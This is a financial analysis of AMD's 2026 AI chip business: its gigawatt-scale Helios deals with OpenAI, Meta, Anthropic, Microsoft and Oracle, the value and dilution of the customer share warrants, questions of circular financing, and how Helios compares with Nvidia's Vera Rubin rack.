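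Oracle's order is much smaller and more specific. AMD reported in its third-quarter 2025 results that Oracle plans a Helios supercluster, a very large group of connected racks that Oracle's cloud customers can rent. The first 50,000 accelerators would fill about 694 racks and draw about 0.17 gigawatts, less than 3% of the OpenAI figure. Oracle plans to add more from 2027, with the number depending on customer demand.

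Meta's deal is nominally as large as OpenAI's, but "up to" 6 gigawatts sets no minimum, so that wording would allow Meta to buy much less. Meta's actions suggest that it intends to buy a lot, though. It designed the wide rack that Helios uses, and AMD said in July that the two companies were designing systems together for gigawatt-scale use. Meta's need for computing is also growing. Su said in November that more than 10 million people had activated Meta's Muse agents in the first six weeks, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call.

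Anthropic's deal is also for a maximum of two gigawatts, and only the first gigawatt has a start date. In a multiyear engineering project, the companies are using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt programs to AMD's accelerators and improve ROCm. AMD will also use Claude widely in its own engineering teams, so each company is the other's customer.

Microsoft's commitment is the hardest to value because AMD said only that Microsoft would deploy Helios "at scale", without giving a number of racks, gigawatts or dollars. Microsoft will install Helios in its Azure cloud to run the most advanced AI models for itself and its customers. Azure will also offer two new kinds of rented server with EPYC CPUs and use more of AMD's networking chips, which brings AMD revenue that doesn't depend on Helios.

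AMD's other named Helios customers include the Saudi company HUMAIN and the cloud providers Tensorwave, Vultr and Cirrascale. Su said many customers wanted Helios at "a more regular scale than gigawatt scale." Government laboratories are buying accelerators for science. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing organization, chose the MI430X for LUMI-AI, due in the second half of 2027. VectorShift (2025) lists supercomputers for the US Department of Energy among AMD's earlier wins. These orders help AMD's reputation more than its revenue, since even the largest scientific supercomputers draw only tens of megawatts, a few percent of a gigawatt.

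### How much is a gigawatt worth to AMD?

AMD has not published a price per gigawatt, and Su's "double-digit billions" could mean anything from $10 billion up. Estimates of the deals' total value narrow the range.

Reuters valued the Meta deal at up to $60 billion over five years, while *AMD surges on Meta partnership announcement* put it at $60 billion to $100 billion. For the OpenAI deal, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, first gave a figure of "tens of billions of dollars", according to Capacity's *AMD and OpenAI forge strategic partnership to deploy 6GW of GPUs*. A month later, AMD put the potential at well over $100 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call. The table divides each total by six gigawatts and multiplies the result by the roughly 3 gigawatts that analysts expect AMD's customers to install in 2027.

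| Estimate | Whole deal | Per gigawatt | 3 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, for Meta | up to $60 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Vivek Arya, for all the deals | – | at least $15 billion | at least $45 billion |
| *AMD surges on Meta partnership announcement*, upper end | $100 billion | $16.7 billion | $50 billion |
| AMD, for OpenAI | well over $100 billion | more than $16.7 billion | more than $50 billion |

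The two values for Meta may differ because of timing. If Meta installed only 4 of its 6 gigawatts within the five years, $60 billion would equal Arya's figure of $15 billion per gigawatt. The estimates may also assume different equipment. A gigawatt can refer to the chips alone or to the whole building with its cooling, and AMD earns more from a rack that also has its CPUs and network cards. Prices for the MI500 and later generations, which would make up much of the OpenAI and Meta deals, are unknown.

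AMD's own forecasts offer a rough check. On the August call, the Cantor analyst C.J. Muse calculated that they implied about $30 billion of Instinct revenue in 2027, or $10 billion for each of the 3 gigawatts. Su replied that the number was "probably too low." In November, AMD raised its forecasts. It now expected total revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027, server CPU revenue to double, and the Data Center segment to supply more than 80% of revenue, Eastmoney reported. With AMD's fourth-quarter guidance of $17 billion, revenue for 2026 would be about $52 billion. If about $17.5 billion of that comes from server CPUs, which fits the estimates for the first three quarters, the sums for 2027 are:

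Total revenue: $52 billion × 1.8 = about $94 billion

Data Center segment: $94 billion × 0.8 = about $75 billion

AI: $75 billion − (2 × $17.5 billion) = about $40 billion

Spread over 3 gigawatts, $40 billion is about $13 billion per gigawatt, near the middle of the range. The figure could be higher, because AMD said "more than" 80% both times. But some of the $40 billion will come from customers outside the gigawatt deals, which would lower it.

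### Why do these companies want a second supplier?

All five also use Nvidia's accelerators, and most have a third source. Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's AI chips. Meta designs its own accelerator, MTIA, and Microsoft designs one called Maia. When OpenAI signed with AMD, it already planned to install a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in late 2026 and was developing a chip with Broadcom, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A person familiar with the AMD deal said it did not change those plans.

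So AMD's systems mostly add to what these companies buy elsewhere. RTÉ also cited a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of reaching 250 gigawatts by 2033. AMD's 6 gigawatts would be 2.4% of that. A company that wants so much computing has good reason to buy from every supplier that can deliver, especially while memory and advanced packaging are scarce.

A second supplier also helps buyers negotiate. A company that can run its models only on Nvidia's chips has to accept Nvidia's prices and delivery dates or go without. Once its software also works on AMD's chips, it can threaten to move some of its spending. That threat is useful even if the company installs fewer AMD racks than it announced, which is one reason to be careful with deals for "up to" a certain amount.

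OpenAI plans to use its MI450 chips for inference, according to *OpenAI's latest multi-billion dollar chip deal*, and Microsoft's racks are for inference too. Starting with inference is easier than moving a large training run to a new chip. A customer can copy a finished model to the new racks, send them a small part of its users' questions, and send more as the racks prove reliable. The large memory of AMD's accelerators is also most useful for inference. AMD estimates that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's competing rack, but the estimate covers a single model and uses projected rental prices.

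Moving software to AMD's chips is also getting easier. Su told analysts that one Anthropic engineer, using Claude, got the company's latest model running well on a rack of MI355X chips within a weekend. Serving millions of people with a model is much harder than getting it to run, and the account comes from AMD, which sells the chips. If the example is typical, it both helps and hurts AMD, because AI could presumably move a model to Google's chips, or back to Nvidia's, just as quickly.

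Chips that customers design themselves compete with AMD's for the same power and floor space. A company that designs a chip for its own models avoids paying AMD's profit margin, but the first chip takes years and the models may change in the meantime. According to Eastmoney's summary of the November call, customers weigh deployment cost, flexibility and speed. Amazon and Google, which have gone furthest with their own AI chips, are not among the Helios customers AMD has named. AMD still earns money when a custom chip, such as OpenAI's, is paired with EPYC host processors.

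OpenAI and Meta have one more reason to buy from AMD, because their warrants give them AMD shares as they install its accelerators.

### How much had AMD delivered by November 2026?

The gigawatt deals added almost nothing to the $6.7 billion in data center revenue for the second quarter, because Helios was not yet shipping. But some of these customers were already buying older Instinct chips.

By November 3, all five large customers had their first racks online, even Anthropic, whose first gigawatt isn't due to start until 2027.

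"Online" could mean that the racks were being tested or that they were serving many users. Su said customers were running their latest models, while *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026), citing Reuters, said Meta was testing early systems. Both can be true, since a company would test a new rack with the models it plans to run. Neither account shows that the racks were handling large numbers of requests from the public.

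The fourth quarter should bring the first deliveries large enough to show in AMD's results. Eastmoney reported that AMD expected AI revenue to exceed server CPU revenue that quarter. If PC, gaming and embedded chips bring in about $4.8 billion, as they did in the third quarter, AMD's revenue guidance of $17 billion implies about $12.2 billion for the Data Center segment. AI would account for perhaps $6 billion to $7 billion of that.

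Even if all of that came from Helios, it would pay for only 0.4 to 0.7 gigawatts, at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. The three largest deals total 14 gigawatts. OpenAI's and Meta's plans cover several generations of chips, so a small start is not a sign of trouble. But when AMD's valuation passed $1 trillion, nearly all the revenue that investors expect from these customers was still to come, and that remained true in November.

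### What if a large customer can't pay, or has nowhere to put the racks?

AMD lists the "loss of a significant customer" among the risks in its press releases. This is standard legal language, but it will matter more in 2027. The 3 gigawatts planned for that year could be one each for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, although neither Arya nor Su broke the number down that way. If so, at $10 billion to $16.7 billion per gigawatt, each customer would account for 11% to 18% of AMD's revenue of about $94 billion, and the three together for about a third to a half. If one of them put off half of its gigawatt until 2028, AMD's 2027 revenue would be $5 billion to $8 billion lower, or 5% to 9%.

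US accounting rules require companies to disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of revenue. But AMD's future reports may not show how much it depends on each AI company, because the customer in the accounts is whoever pays AMD, which could be a cloud provider or a manufacturer that builds the racks.

Meta and Microsoft can fund the racks from their large, profitable businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors and lenders and have also promised large sums to other suppliers. Selling through cloud providers protects AMD from some of the risk that an AI company can't pay. If Microsoft buys a rack and rents it to an AI company that later runs short of money, Microsoft has already paid AMD. But Microsoft would have little reason to order more racks for a tenant that can't pay, so AMD could still lose future sales.

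Even a customer with enough money needs a data center that can house and power the racks. A one-gigawatt site needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, along with land, a grid connection and liquid cooling. OpenAI planned to put its first gigawatt of AMD chips in a new facility, separate from the data centers it had already announced. In November 2025, Su said AMD and OpenAI were already planning several quarters ahead to make sure that power and parts would be available, Constellation Research reported.

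Analysts have repeatedly asked whether data centers will be ready in time, including Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs in August. Su said she saw nothing that made her doubt AMD's targets, but that results could vary with how quickly new capacity opened. AMD was timing its deliveries to match its customers' construction.

Su was more specific by November, when an analyst asked whether customers would have the financing and land for about 3 gigawatts in 2027. Kovar quotes her as saying that AMD had planned the expansion jointly with customers and "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the individual data centers. This is a fairly strong answer about sites and power, because an order assigned to a specific data center is more likely to go ahead than a general ambition. In the quoted reply, Su doesn't address financing. Although AMD can check whether a building has electricity, it can't know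 whether investors will still be willing to fund OpenAI and Anthropic a year later.

AMD has to spend money before it knows whether customers will follow through on their orders. Its inventory rose from about $8.5 billion at the end of June to $11.5 billion three months later, mostly to prepare for data center sales. If one customer fell behind while demand exceeds supply, AMD could probably sell that customer's Helios racks to others waiting for them. A general fall in AI spending would be much worse, because several large customers could cut their orders at once and leave AMD with parts that few others need. AMD had a smaller version of this problem in 2025, when it wrote down its MI308 inventory.

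## Why does AMD give customers warrants on its shares, and what do they cost?

OpenAI and Meta can each buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent a share if they buy enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rises far enough. Each company would pay $1.6 million for the full amount, which would be worth $96 billion at $600 a share. AMD would create new shares instead of paying cash, so the cost falls on its existing shareholders, who would own a smaller part of the company.

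AMD said OpenAI's warrant was meant to "further align strategic interests." The warrants let OpenAI and Meta make money when AMD does well. Both have to spend engineers' time adapting software to AMD's chips, and a stake in AMD gives them another reason to do that work. A price cut of the same value would have reduced the cash AMD collects on every rack, just when it has to pay for large quantities of parts in advance.

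Warrants aren't the only reason customers buy from AMD. The warrant note in AMD's second-quarter *Form 10-Q* names only OpenAI and Meta, but Microsoft and Oracle are buying Helios too. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research, quoted in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026), thought the incentives had mattered for some sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. Oracle's and Microsoft's orders support this view, though neither is known to be nearly as large as OpenAI's or Meta's.

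### How does a customer get its shares?

Each warrant consists of several portions, called tranches. AMD set out the conditions in its *Form 10-Q* and in a February filing on the Meta warrant, which Boardroom Alpha reproduced. To get the shares in a tranche, the customer goes through four steps:

1. The customer buys a set amount of Instinct accelerators. The first tranche requires the shipment of one gigawatt, and the full 160 million shares require purchases of six.
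2. AMD's share price reaches the target for that tranche. The targets rise to $600 for the last one. Once the customer has bought enough chips and the price has reached the target, the tranche vests.
3. The customer meets further technical and commercial conditions. Only then can it use, or exercise, that part of the warrant.
4. The customer pays one cent a share, and AMD issues the new shares.

Chips bought by an authorized third party count along with those the customer buys itself, which matters because OpenAI and Meta will get AMD computing power through several cloud providers.

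OpenAI's warrant expires on October 5, 2030, and Meta's on February 23, 2031. A customer that delays its purchases too long will lose the right to some of the shares. The first Helios racks for both companies arrived in the third quarter of 2026, so OpenAI has about four years to buy 6 gigawatts, or 1.5 gigawatts a year. Meta has a few months longer. Together they would need to buy nearly 3 gigawatts a year, about as much as analysts expect all of AMD's customers to install in 2027.

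No shares had vested by September 26, the end of the third quarter, according to AMD's quarterly filing (International Business Times, *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion*, 2026). AMD didn't expect OpenAI or Meta to be able to exercise their warrants within 60 days of November 18 (Scott, *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*, 2026). AMD would therefore issue no shares under the warrants before mid-January 2027, unless deliveries go much faster than it expects.

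### How large a discount is this?

A full warrant is worth 160 million times AMD's share price, since the one-cent payment is too small to matter. The table compares that value with three estimates of what a customer will spend on 6 gigawatts. The lowest is Reuters' figure for Meta, the middle one uses Vivek Arya's $15 billion per gigawatt, and the highest is the upper end of the estimates for Meta.

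| AMD share price | Value of one full warrant | Share of $60 billion | Share of $90 billion | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $214 (February 24, the day of the Meta deal) | $34 billion | 57% | 38% | 34% |
| $453.46 (November 23) | $73 billion | 121% | 81% | 73% |
| $600 (final price target) | $96 billion | 160% | 107% | 96% |

The warrant works like a discount that grows with the share price. At $600 a share, AMD's shareholders would give each customer stock worth about as much as the customer had paid for AMD's chips. OpenAI may spend more than the table assumes, since AMD put that deal's potential at well over $100 billion. Even if OpenAI spent $150 billion, the discount at that share price would be 64%.

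A customer can get the whole discount only if AMD's shares reach $600, nearly three times their $214 price when Meta signed. Below $600, neither customer can earn its last tranche of warrants, however many chips it buys. An ordinary price cut would cost AMD the same whether its shares rose or fell, while the warrants cost existing shareholders the most after those shareholders have made large gains.

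The cost still looks high next to the profit on the chips. Suppose that AMD earns a gross margin of 50% on accelerators, slightly below its company average, and a customer spends $100 billion. AMD's gross profit is then $50 billion, and the full warrant is worth the same amount at this share price:

$50 billion ÷ 160 million = $312.50

At any higher price, the full warrant is worth more than AMD's gross profit on the deal. At late-2026 prices, the deals therefore benefit AMD's existing shareholders only if they bring something beyond the sales themselves. They may improve AMD's software, give the company orders large enough to secure scarce memory and packaging, or persuade other customers to trust its racks. Anthropic and Microsoft signed up after OpenAI and Meta, but they might have done so without those deals.

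Another way to measure the cost is dilution, the reduction in each existing owner's portion of the company. AMD had 1,656,317,509 shares on November 18, according to Scott, so 320 million more would be an increase of 19.3%. OpenAI and Meta would own 16.2% of the enlarged company if they kept all their shares. For an existing share to be worth as much as it would have been without the deals, they have to raise AMD's total value by the same 19.3%:

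(1,656 million + 320 million) ÷ 1,656 million = 1.193

Investors knew about Meta's warrant when AMD's shares rose 8.8% on February 24, so they seem to have expected the deal to leave existing owners better off even after the dilution. But Meta's full warrant was then worth $34 billion at the market price, not $96 billion.

AMD would have been worth about $1.2 trillion at its September 21 share price if all 320 million warrant shares had been counted.

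### Do the warrants make the orders firmer?

Both deals leave the customer some freedom to buy less than 6 gigawatts, and the warrants give it a reason to buy the full amount. AMD's summary of the Meta warrant doesn't give the size of each tranche, but if there were six equal tranches, one for each gigawatt, each would contain about 26.7 million shares. At $600 a share, the last tranche would be worth about $16 billion. Estimates of the price of a gigawatt range from $10 billion to $16.7 billion, so the last tranche would cover nearly all of the sixth gigawatt's price, or more than all of it. Scott describes the last tranche as the largest, which would make the incentive even stronger.

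If AMD's shares never reached the $600 target, the last tranche would be worth nothing and the customer would have much less reason to buy the sixth gigawatt. The warrants therefore give customers a much stronger reason to complete their orders when AMD is already doing well than when its shares are weak, which may be when AMD needs the orders most.

### What changed when the shares passed $600?

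AMD closed at $615.52 on September 21, above $600, the highest price target in Meta's warrant. Crossing $600, which Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* described as a key threshold, gave Meta no shares because the warrant has other conditions. Meta would still have to buy 6 gigawatts of chips to earn the last tranche, and AMD had only just begun to ship Helios.

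Even the first tranche of each warrant probably won't vest before 2027. It requires one gigawatt of deliveries to that warrant's holder, and fourth-quarter Helios deliveries to all customers combined should total less than that. Colliander reported that Jean Hu told analysts AMD expected to say more about the timing during 2027.

It is less clear whether the share price on September 21 met the price condition permanently. In its summary, AMD gives the targets but doesn't specify whether one closing price is enough or the shares must average $600 over some period, or whether the price must still be that high when the customer reaches 6 gigawatts.

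How the $600 target is measured matters because the shares soon fell. They closed at $504.80 on October 30 and $466.84 on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). If one close above $600 is enough, OpenAI and Meta may already have met the hardest price target. If they need an average of $600 over a long period, or a price of $600 at the time of the last purchase, AMD's shares may have to rise 32% from their November 23 price.

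### Why did the warrants cost AMD $1.1 billion in one quarter?

US accounting rules treat shares that a company gives to a customer as a price cut. The company estimates the award's value on the grant date, then subtracts part of that value from revenue as it delivers the products. AMD's reported revenue from OpenAI and Meta should therefore be somewhat lower than what those customers pay.

AMD's shares closed at about $197 on February 23, the date of Meta's warrant. The 160 million shares were worth about $31 billion at that price, or roughly $5 billion per gigawatt. The deduction from revenue should be much smaller, because the warrant depends partly on the share price tripling and is therefore worth less than the shares.

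Later changes in a warrant's value can reduce AMD's profit but not its revenue. AMD classifies both warrants as liabilities, or obligations to the holders, until they meet certain conditions for counting as equity. It therefore has to revalue them every quarter. Colliander reported that their value depends mainly on AMD's share price. If the share price rises, the liability grows and AMD records a cost.

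The warrants had no effect on AMD's accounts in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, as deliveries under the two deals began, AMD recorded a charge of $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share. The quarter ended five days after AMD's valuation passed $1 trillion, so the rise in its share price in September probably made the charge larger.

The charge was still less than 1% of the $155 billion that International Business Times calculated for all 320 million shares in early November. This is probably because AMD recognizes the cost of the warrants as it ships the chips, and it had shipped only a small part of the 12 gigawatts. Hu expected the quarterly revaluations to grow. But if AMD's shares end the year well below their late-September price, the liability already on the books will shrink, adding to profit.

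AMD leaves the warrant charge out of its adjusted results. It earned $1.46 a share in the third quarter under standard accounting rules and $2.09 on an adjusted basis. The 63-cent difference is slightly less than the charge, so the other adjustments nearly canceled out. Eastmoney noted that the revaluation doesn't affect free cash flow either.

Adjusted earnings per share leave out the warrants entirely, because AMD excludes the charge and its diluted share count doesn't include the warrant shares. AMD has a reasonable case for excluding the charge, which uses no cash and moves with its share price. With all 320 million warrant shares in the count, adjusted earnings per share would have been about $1.75 instead of $2.09. As a forecast, that overstates the reduction, since AMD would also have the profit from 12 gigawatts of chips by the time it issued all those shares. Some of the cost will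 show up in adjusted earnings per share as tranches vest and the new shares enter the count.

### What money does AMD put into its customers?

AMD also invests in some of its customers and promises to cover certain costs if its partners can't pay. These arrangements involve AMD's own cash, some of which it may spend before the chip sales come in.

| Arrangement | Amount | When AMD pays |
|---|---|---|
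| Purchase of Meta shares | $1 billion | When it buys the shares |
| Investment in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Through 2028, if certain conditions are met |
| Guarantees of partners' data center leases | Up to $4.1 billion at the end of June | If a partner defaults |
| Cloud computing contracts | Not stated separately | Over several years |

AMD announced its investment in Meta on October 28, 2026, as part of a larger sale of Meta shares to which Nvidia had already committed $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running there*). Its investment in Anthropic came with the chip deal in July (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*). AMD's *Form 10-Q* doesn't name Anthropic, but it lists new investment commitments of the same size.

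The lease guarantees help partners rent data centers. A landlord may not trust a young company to pay rent for 15 years, so AMD promises to pay if the partner can't. AMD sometimes receives warrants in return, presumably on the partner's shares. The most AMD could owe falls as the partners pay their rent.

AMD has also agreed to rent computing capacity from cloud providers for several years. It plans to use the capacity itself or pass it on to others, and it owes less if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. These contracts are part of AMD's $30.3 billion of purchase commitments. Most of that total is probably for wafers and other parts, since $17.4 billion was due by the end of 2026.

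The first three arrangements could cost AMD up to $10.1 billion. AMD had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford them, but not easily while also building up inventory. Dina (2026) reported in *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time after a record quarter* that free cash flow fell by almost two-thirds in the third quarter. AMD has also signed data center leases of its own, with about $14 billion in future payments that had not yet begun.

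### Is this circular financing?

Circular financing means a supplier funds its own sales. In the simplest case, AMD would give a customer $1 billion, the customer would spend it on AMD's chips, and AMD would report $1 billion of revenue. Investors might mistake this revenue for strong demand even though no outside money had come in.

Critics quoted by Colliander see a wider pattern in which AI companies are at once each other's customers, suppliers and investors. The chipmaker Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in connection with a $20 billion commitment, and the chip designer Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. If one of these companies runs out of money, its suppliers lose both sales and the value of their investments.

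OpenAI and Meta must each buy a gigawatt of chips before they get any shares, and AMD gives them no cash. The sales that lead to a payout are therefore real and paid for with money from sources other than AMD. This differs from the simplest form of circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer the cash to buy its products.

After the first tranche, however, a customer could sell its AMD shares and spend the money on more AMD chips. If the six tranches were equal, each would be worth about $12 billion at the November 23 price, roughly the cost of another gigawatt. AMD made such sales easier the same day by registering all 320 million warrant shares for resale. This doesn't mean that either customer plans to sell, but if they do sell quickly, they will no longer share AMD's interests as it intended.

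Investors who buy the shares would supply the money in this loop, and AMD's existing owners would bear the cost through dilution. The loop also works only while AMD's share price is high. If the shares fell sharply, OpenAI and Meta would have less valuable stock to sell and might miss the later price targets, leaving them with less money for chips and less reason to buy them. AMD's sales could therefore come to depend on its own share price, which is a greater danger than the sales being fake.

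AMD's investment in Meta is hardly circular. It amounts to less than 2% of what Meta may spend on AMD's systems, and Meta can pay for the chips without it. In return, AMD gets Meta shares that it may be able to sell later. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*, reported that Meta uses millions of AMD's EPYC CPUs, so Meta was already a major customer.

The Anthropic deal is much closer to the critics' description. Two gigawatts would cost about $20 billion to $33 billion, so AMD could supply 15% to 25% of the money. Anthropic also depends more on outside investors than Meta does. But AMD would get a stake in Anthropic, and such stakes can pay off: AMD's investments in companies that had recently gone public were up $425 million at the end of June. It is still fair to treat part of AMD's sales to Anthropic as a swap of chips for shares until Anthropic has paid AMD much more than AMD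 invests.

The lease guarantees involve less money, but AMD might have to pay at a worse time. Partners are most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak, so AMD would owe their rent just as its own sales were falling, and it might struggle to find new tenants for the buildings. AMD can survive a loss of $4.1 billion, so the guarantees don't threaten the company at their present size. They would become more worrying if AMD needed many more of them to get its racks installed.

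The cloud contracts are circular to the extent that AMD rents back its own chips, because a cloud provider could buy them partly on the basis of AMD's promise to pay for using them. AMD needs a lot of computing to develop and test software, and if it uses the capacity for that, the rent is an ordinary business cost. But if AMD has to pay for capacity that neither it nor anyone else needs, it has partly funded the original chip sale itself.

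## How close is AMD to Nvidia in AI chips?

AMD's newest AI rack is about equal to Nvidia's in specifications, but AMD's sales are still far behind. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was more than 12 times AMD's, and more than half of AMD's probably came from CPUs.

### How do the two businesses compare?

The companies' quarters end about a month apart. The table pairs AMD's results with Nvidia's summer figures, from its *Quarterly Results* (2026), and with the figures Nvidia published on November 17.

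| | AMD, Q2 2026 | Nvidia, quarter to July 26 | AMD, Q3 2026 | Nvidia, quarter to October 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $11.5 billion | $96.2 billion | $13.4 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data center revenue | $6.7 billion | $89.0 billion | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Change from a year earlier | +107% | +117% | +97% | +110% |

Nvidia's data center revenue grew faster than AMD's in both comparisons, so AMD fell slightly further behind in the same year that its share price nearly tripled. AMD grew faster from one quarter to the next, at 27% against Nvidia's 21%, but Nvidia's increase added $18.6 billion, more than twice the total revenue of AMD's Data Center segment.

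The gap is wider in accelerators alone. For AMD's GPU revenue, the next table uses Sharma's estimate for the second quarter and the earlier estimates based on AMD's statements for the third and fourth. Nvidia's fourth-quarter figure assumes that data centers bring in 93% of its revenue, as they did in the autumn. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives Nvidia's forecast for total fourth-quarter revenue as $130 billion, which includes an extra week.

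| | AMD's AI revenue | Nvidia's data center revenue | AMD's share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | $2.8 billion | $89.0 billion | 3% |
| Q3 2026 | up to $4 billion | $107.6 billion | up to 3.6% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | $6–7 billion | about $121 billion | about 5% |

These shares slightly understate AMD's position, because Nvidia's revenue includes CPUs and a lot of networking equipment. But they also leave out every other maker of AI chips, and including those would lower AMD's share. AMD's own forecasts imply AI revenue of about $40 billion in 2027, an amount Nvidia's data center business took in about every five weeks in the autumn. That would raise AMD's share to about 8% if Nvidia stopped growing.

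Nvidia is also more profitable. Its gross margin was 75% in the summer quarter, compared with AMD's 54% (about 56% on an adjusted basis). Nvidia had 8 times AMD's revenue but 32 times its operating profit, $63.7 billion against $1.99 billion. Nvidia's operating expenses were about twice AMD's but less than 9% of its own revenue. AMD has to divide its smaller budget among accelerators, server CPUs, and chips for PCs, consoles and embedded systems.

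Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January, secwatch.observer reported. That would still leave it plenty of room to cut prices if AMD became a serious threat.

Nvidia also has an advantage in supply. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the autumn quarter, while AMD had $30.3 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June. The two companies may count different things, but the difference is so large that Nvidia has probably reserved far more memory and packaging for 2027.

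### How does Helios compare with Nvidia's rack?

Nvidia combines 72 Rubin accelerators with 36 of its own Vera CPUs in its current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. By mid-November the rack was shipping at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and the smaller cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius. Most of the figures below come from StorageReview.

| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
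| Accelerator memory | 31 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 petabytes a second | 1.6 petabytes a second |
| Peak speed, 4-bit numbers | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops (3.6 in Nvidia's marketing) |
| Peak speed, 8-bit numbers | 1.4 exaflops | 1.3 exaflops |
| Links to other accelerators in the rack | 3.6 terabytes a second each | 3.6 terabytes a second each |
| Network links to other racks | 2,400 gigabits a second per accelerator | 1,600 gigabits a second per accelerator |
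| Link to the CPU | 0.26 terabytes a second per accelerator | 1.8 terabytes a second for two accelerators |
| Cabinet | Double width | Single width |

AMD's clearest advantage is 50% more memory. Its lead in bandwidth is only 6%, even though each MI455X has 12 stacks of memory and each Rubin has eight. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained that Nvidia made up the difference by running each connection 40% faster:

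MI455X: 12 stacks × 2,048 connections × 7.6 gigabits a second ÷ 8 = about 23,300 gigabytes a second

Rubin: 8 stacks × 2,048 connections × 10.7 gigabits a second ÷ 8 = about 21,900 gigabytes a second

Memory makers struggled to meet Nvidia's specification, which delayed Rubin, but they had solved the problem by July. Nvidia now depends on faster memory that is harder to make, while AMD needs 50% more memory stacks per accelerator than Nvidia does.

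Both companies can claim the lead in computing speed. AMD compares its peak speed with Nvidia's figure for dense calculations, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026) notes that Nvidia's 3.6 exaflops is for sparse calculations, which are faster because the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. Not every model benefits from this. The difference between dense and sparse figures probably explains why TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* found AMD ahead per accelerator but Nvidia ahead on its published figures for the whole rack.

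Even the dense figures measure different work, because the two companies use different 4-bit formats. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so chips store a scale for each small block of numbers and multiply by it. Nvidia's format has a finely adjustable scale for every 16 numbers, while the basic version of AMD's has a coarser scale for every 32. Nvidia's format usually causes less rounding error, so a model using it may give better answers at the same number of calculations per second.

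Peak speed is also hard to reach. AMD told StorageReview that it had measured about 20 petaflops on an MI455X in 4-bit arithmetic, half the advertised peak, even with the calculation size that suits the chip best. Memory speed was much closer to its limit, at 20 of a possible 23.3 terabytes a second.

Nvidia has a large advantage in the link between CPU and accelerator. Even if two Rubins share their link equally, each gets 3.5 times as much bandwidth as an MI455X. This helps when conversations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory and have to move to the CPU's memory. AMD attaches its network cards directly to the accelerators, whereas Nvidia sends network traffic through the CPU, so AMD's rack should be better at jobs that span many racks. In AMD's simulation of a training run on 8,000 accelerators, the benefit of its third network card was about 13%.

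### Are AMD's claims about speed and cost plausible?

AMD claims that Helios produces 10% to 15% more tokens per second per accelerator than Vera Rubin, and up to 30% more tokens per dollar. According to the footnotes of AMD's July announcement, both numbers come from modeling, not from side-by-side tests of the two racks. AMD compared its own estimate of Helios's speed with modeled figures that Nvidia had published. The comparison used Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output.

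A simple estimate suggests that the speed claim is at least reasonable. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, the rack needs all of them for each round of tokens, and every conversation takes up 1 gigabyte. If memory is the only limit, the racks compare like this when full:

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that fit | 29,100 | 18,700 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 54 | 76 |
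| Total tokens per second | 1.57 million | 1.43 million |

Helios would produce about 10% more tokens in total than Nvidia's rack, but it would answer each user more slowly. If both racks had to deliver 76 tokens a second to each user, Helios would need to leave some of its memory empty, and its lead would shrink to about 7%. Limits on arithmetic and communication would make the actual output of both racks much lower, but Helios's 50% advantage in memory would still lead to a much smaller advantage in output.

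The claim about cost depends at least as much on price. If Helios is 10% to 15% faster and produces 30% more tokens per dollar, AMD must have assumed that an hour on its accelerator costs 12% to 15% less than an hour on Nvidia's:

1.15 ÷ 1.30 = 0.88

1.10 ÷ 1.30 = 0.85

AMD used its own projection of rental prices, which neither company fully controls. Nvidia could also respond by cutting its prices. If it cut them by 12% to 15% and its costs stayed the same, its gross margin would fall from about 75% to about 71%. A 15% cut would lower AMD's gross margin on accelerators from perhaps 50% to 41%, so AMD would use up its margin first in a price war.

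Neither claim accounts for power use. Helios draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on the workload, but AMD's comparison measures tokens per accelerator. A customer with a fixed supply of electricity would need to know tokens per watt, and would also need room for a cabinet twice as wide.

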